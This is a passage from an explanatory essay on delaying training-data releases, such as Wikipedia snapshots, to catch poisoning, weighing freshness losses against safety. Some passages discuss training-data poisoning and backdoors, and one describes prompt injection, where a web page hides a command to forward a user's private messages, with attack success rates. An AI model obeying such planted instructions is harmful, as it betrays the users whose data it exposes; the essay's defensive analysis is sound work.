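A hold delays good contributions along with bad ones. A model trained on held data may lack recent facts, such as the winner of last week's election. It may also do slightly worse on new text, because vocabulary, subjects and page formats keep changing. And it may repeat a mistake that someone corrected during the wait, or a private detail that someone deleted.

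### How performance falls as data ages

Language models do worse on text from after their training period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained only on pre-1918 Polish, recounts that Lazaridou and colleagues showed this in 2021 and found that making models larger doesn't fix it by itself. In 2022, Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks and found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

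Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web corpora, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested each model on text from every year in its corpus and calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on the test year itself, allows for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess was smallest for neighboring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when a model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text, which is unfortunate for anyone considering a hold, since users always come after the training data.

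Some of this drift comes from changes in how Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017 it widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the corpora doubled or tripled. The experiment also compared whole years, so it can't measure the effect of a one-day or one-month delay.

### Subjects that age fast and subjects that hardly age

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used finer time steps, training models on 114 Common Crawl archives from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time and in order. They then measured perplexity on different kinds of text from before, during and after each model's latest training month.

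The table shows how much higher perplexity was on later text than on text from about the same time as the latest training data. The figures are for a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on new data at each step. They are converted from the researchers' logarithmic scores, which compare each result with that of a model trained on all the archives.

| Test text | Rise in perplexity on later text |
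|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library from 2016 | 19% |
| General web pages | 17% |
| News sites | 11% |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 10% |
| Names in Wikipedia passages that had changed | 5% |
| Names in Wikipedia passages that hadn't changed | 3% |
| Documentation for NumPy, a numerical library from 1995 | −0.5% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | −2% |

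For general web pages, the later text was on average more than three years newer. If perplexity rose steadily over that time, it would increase by about 0.4% per month, so a 90-day hold would raise it by roughly 1% and a one-day hold by about 0.01%. The increase could be faster in the first few months, which an average over several years wouldn't show.

The negative figures mean the model did slightly better on later text. Archives from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics, so a developer could probably hold mathematical text for a year and lose almost nothing. For Stack Overflow and PyTorch, mixing old archives back into the training data made the results worse. Wang and Feizi found a similar split in the headline classifiers they tested, with older data hurting on world news and helping on travel.

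Even a fresh crawl is a poor source of the newest facts. Li and colleagues found that a model's performance on a given month of Wikipedia could peak years after training on that month's crawl. They suggest the crawls may take time to catch up with all of Wikipedia. Holding data back therefore loses less recent knowledge than the length of the hold implies, because much of that knowledge wouldn't have been in the crawl yet.

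Standard tests often combine questions from many years into one score, so a developer who relies on them could easily miss the loss of freshness caused by a hold. Thomas and colleagues evaluated 19 open models on 12 dated sets of questions and tasks. They predicted each model's score for the next year, and using only the latest year's score gave about a third less error than using the average of all earlier years. Someone deciding how long to hold data should therefore test on recent material and compare models trained with and without the newest months of data.

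Even that comparison needs care, because some periods are easier than others, whatever a model was trained on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on newer questions in a test of news knowledge covering 2007 to 2020, but worse on newer papers in a test of predicting scientific citations.

### Catching up later

A hold doesn't have to leave a model permanently out of date, because a developer can train the finished model further on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions taken from daily news.

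Scores on events after the original cutoff rose for five of the six models. The average gain was 0.043 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.09. Gains were larger for more recent events. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, which also shows that such tests measure freshness poorly.

The averages include many answers that got worse as well as many that improved. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, the most improved model got 11.8% of the questions right that it had previously got wrong, but got 6.0% wrong that it had previously got right. The smallest Llama model became slightly worse overall.

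These updates don't need much data. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader one of 40 billion, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. Öncel and colleagues suggest short, regular updates. With a 30-day hold, each update would arrive 30 days late, but the delay wouldn't build up. The smaller set would also be easier to review during the wait.

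### One day and ninety days

Suppose a publisher releases a snapshot every P days and holds each one for T days. Ignoring the time needed to produce the files, the average age of the newest available copy at a random moment is

average age = P/2 + T

A monthly snapshot is about 15 days old on average. A one-day hold raises that to 16 days, and a 90-day hold raises it to 105. Wikimedia Enterprise counts one edit to English Wikipedia every six seconds, which is about 14,400 edits a day and 1.3 million in 90 days, though many of them change no facts.

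Training a model adds a much longer delay. Anthropic's product documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give both cutoff and release dates. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff for Fable 5.2, which the company released on November 9, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the launch date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the day that model was released, but the cutoff in the table comes from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and is less certain.

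| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap | Gap with a further 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 129 days | 219 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 63 days | 153 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 131 days | 221 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 132 days | 222 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 183 days | 273 days |

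Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff. The table counts from the last day of that month, so the true gaps could be up to a month longer. A one-day hold would lengthen these gaps by less than 2%. A 90-day hold would lengthen the longest gap by about half and more than double the shortest.

People also keep using a model long after its release. Anthropic says it won't retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the model's newest training data will be 14 months old. A single cutoff date can also hide large differences between subjects. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Both gaps are 14 months, far longer than any hold considered here.

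Developers could use part of the hold for work they have to do anyway, such as filtering the data and removing duplicates. They could also train on older text first while the newest text waits, but any poison left in the newest text would then come near the end of training, with few clean examples after it to weaken a backdoor.

A one-day hold matters much more for a system that updates every day. Without a hold, a copy of Wikipedia that a company refreshes every night is never more than a day old. The hold doubles this maximum to two days and triples the average age from half a day to a day and a half. The same hold turns a lag of seconds into a full day for a service that follows edits as they happen. That delay would be hard to justify for a service that reports election results, but easier for one that answers questions about medieval history.

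### Live search as a substitute for fresh training data

A model that searches the web can answer a question about yesterday's election even if its training data is a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic support web search with their current models. Wikimedia Enterprise also sells a stream of changes as they happen, and a free account can fetch the latest version of an article up to 50,000 times a month. Search removes much of the reason to hurry new text into training, at least for facts a user might ask about directly.

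Search only partly makes up for stale training data. An organization's administrator can turn it off, and many systems run without it. A model may also fail to search when it should. If a law changed last month and the training data describes the old version without qualification, the user's question may give no sign that the answer is out of date.

Search also exposes the model to unreviewed pages when someone is relying on the answer, as happened with the rabies hoax in DuckDuckGo's summary. The damage is usually easier to undo than training poison, because a false page affects only the answers that draw on it, and removing or blocking the page solves the problem. Poisoned training data continues to affect a model until somebody detects the problem and retrains or replaces the model.

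A page can also contain hidden instructions, such as a command to forward the user's private messages, which an attacker puts there for a model to follow. This attack is called prompt injection. Anthropic (2026) reports how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark. The rate was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for the newer Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5, a larger model. Haiku 5.5 was more vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, at 24.4%. The tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

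These figures show that developers can greatly reduce the risk of hidden commands, but they don't measure whether a model repeats plausible false statements. A model might ignore every hidden command and still repeat an invented date from a page that someone edited five minutes ago. A search system could reduce this risk with a short hold, using the previous version of a Wikipedia article if the latest edit is less than an hour old. Of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, about two-thirds are gone within an hour, according to the 2022 revert curve. The hold would put the system an hour behind on breaking news, so it might need to show users both versions or a notice that the page had just changed.

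### Corrections that arrive during the wait

If the publisher stores the frozen copy for a day without applying the reverts that editors make in the meantime, the release will still contain every bad edit in that copy, and users will have waited a day without any benefit.

Applying reverts leaves the copy out of date. If a minister resigns the day after the freeze, the released copy will still say that the minister is in office, because the edit that adds the resignation to the live article is not a revert. An honest mistake will also survive if someone fixes it by rewriting the sentence instead of reverting the edit. The publisher could instead accept all later edits by trusted editors. This would capture more corrections, but they would be harder to merge into the old text, and edits from the last hours before release would have had almost no time for review.

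Deletions are a better argument for a hold, because waiting can make the model more current about what people have taken down. Suppose someone takes down a page containing their medical details two weeks after a crawl. A developer who trained immediately would already have used the page and would find it difficult to remove its influence from the model. A developer with a 30-day hold could drop the page before training, provided they checked for deletions.

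Some corrections already take so long that any reasonable hold would add little to the delay. For Wikipedia's citations of withdrawn papers, a 90-day hold would lengthen the median correction time by less than 7%.

A model may also keep giving outdated answers after training on newer text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about answering legal questions, describes a test of eight models on medical conclusions that can change as new evidence appears. The models often gave the outdated conclusion because older literature made up so much of their training data. Training on a correction a month sooner wouldn't help much if a hundred older documents contradicted it.

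Repeated crawls make this imbalance worse. In the archives that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30% to 40% of the addresses were new. The dataset excludes duplicates within each archive but not between archives, so a corrected page can sit beside several uncorrected copies. Li and colleagues point out that removing duplicates between archives could discard an updated page because most of its text matches the older version. A developer who wants corrections to count should keep the newest reviewed copy of each page and drop the others, although the dataset's makers found that removing duplicates across archives lowered the overall quality of the text.

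### Making the risky material wait longer

A publisher can reduce the cost by giving most contributions a short hold and the riskiest a long one. If 95% of edits wait one day and 5% wait 90 days, the average wait is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.45 days

The 95% and 5% are only an illustration, and the right split would vary between wikis. While an edit waits, the publisher can use the article's previous version, so readers of the corpus miss only the change. A new article has no previous version and would have to be left out.

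It makes sense to hold edits from new accounts longer, since an attacker who wants many accounts will find it easiest to create them, though a patient attacker can let them age before using them. The longer hold also delays edits from honest newcomers, who may be the first to report something from a region with few regular editors. Their edits still appear on the live page because only the training copy is held, so the delay shouldn't discourage them as pre-publication review might.

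Quiet pages seem well suited to long holds because few of them contain urgent news. But they have so few readers that a bad edit may go unnoticed during the hold, so someone should review them before release. A publisher could ask reviewers to start with quiet pages that have just received a large edit from someone new to the subject, which would be a small share of all quiet pages.

For linked images, a developer could hold only the pictures from recently sold domains until someone had compared them with the originals, and use the rest immediately.

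Setting the hold by subject is risky because an attacker could put poison in the subjects with the shortest holds. The results of Li and colleagues suggest a short hold for software documentation and a long one for mathematics, but a page about a new programming library may have few readers and no experienced editors to catch the poison. A short hold is safer on a page that changes quickly and is closely watched, such as an article about a current election.

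Urgent corrections need an exemption from the delay, and, as with software security updates, someone other than the author should decide what is urgent. A warning that a medicine is dangerous shouldn't wait 90 days while the released text still recommends it. But the exemption should cover only the corrected sentence, so that an attacker can't use a real emergency to add a page of other text. When the facts are in doubt, the publisher can remove the disputed sentence from the frozen copy and hold the replacement for the usual delay. The model then lacks a fact for a while, but live search can often supply it.
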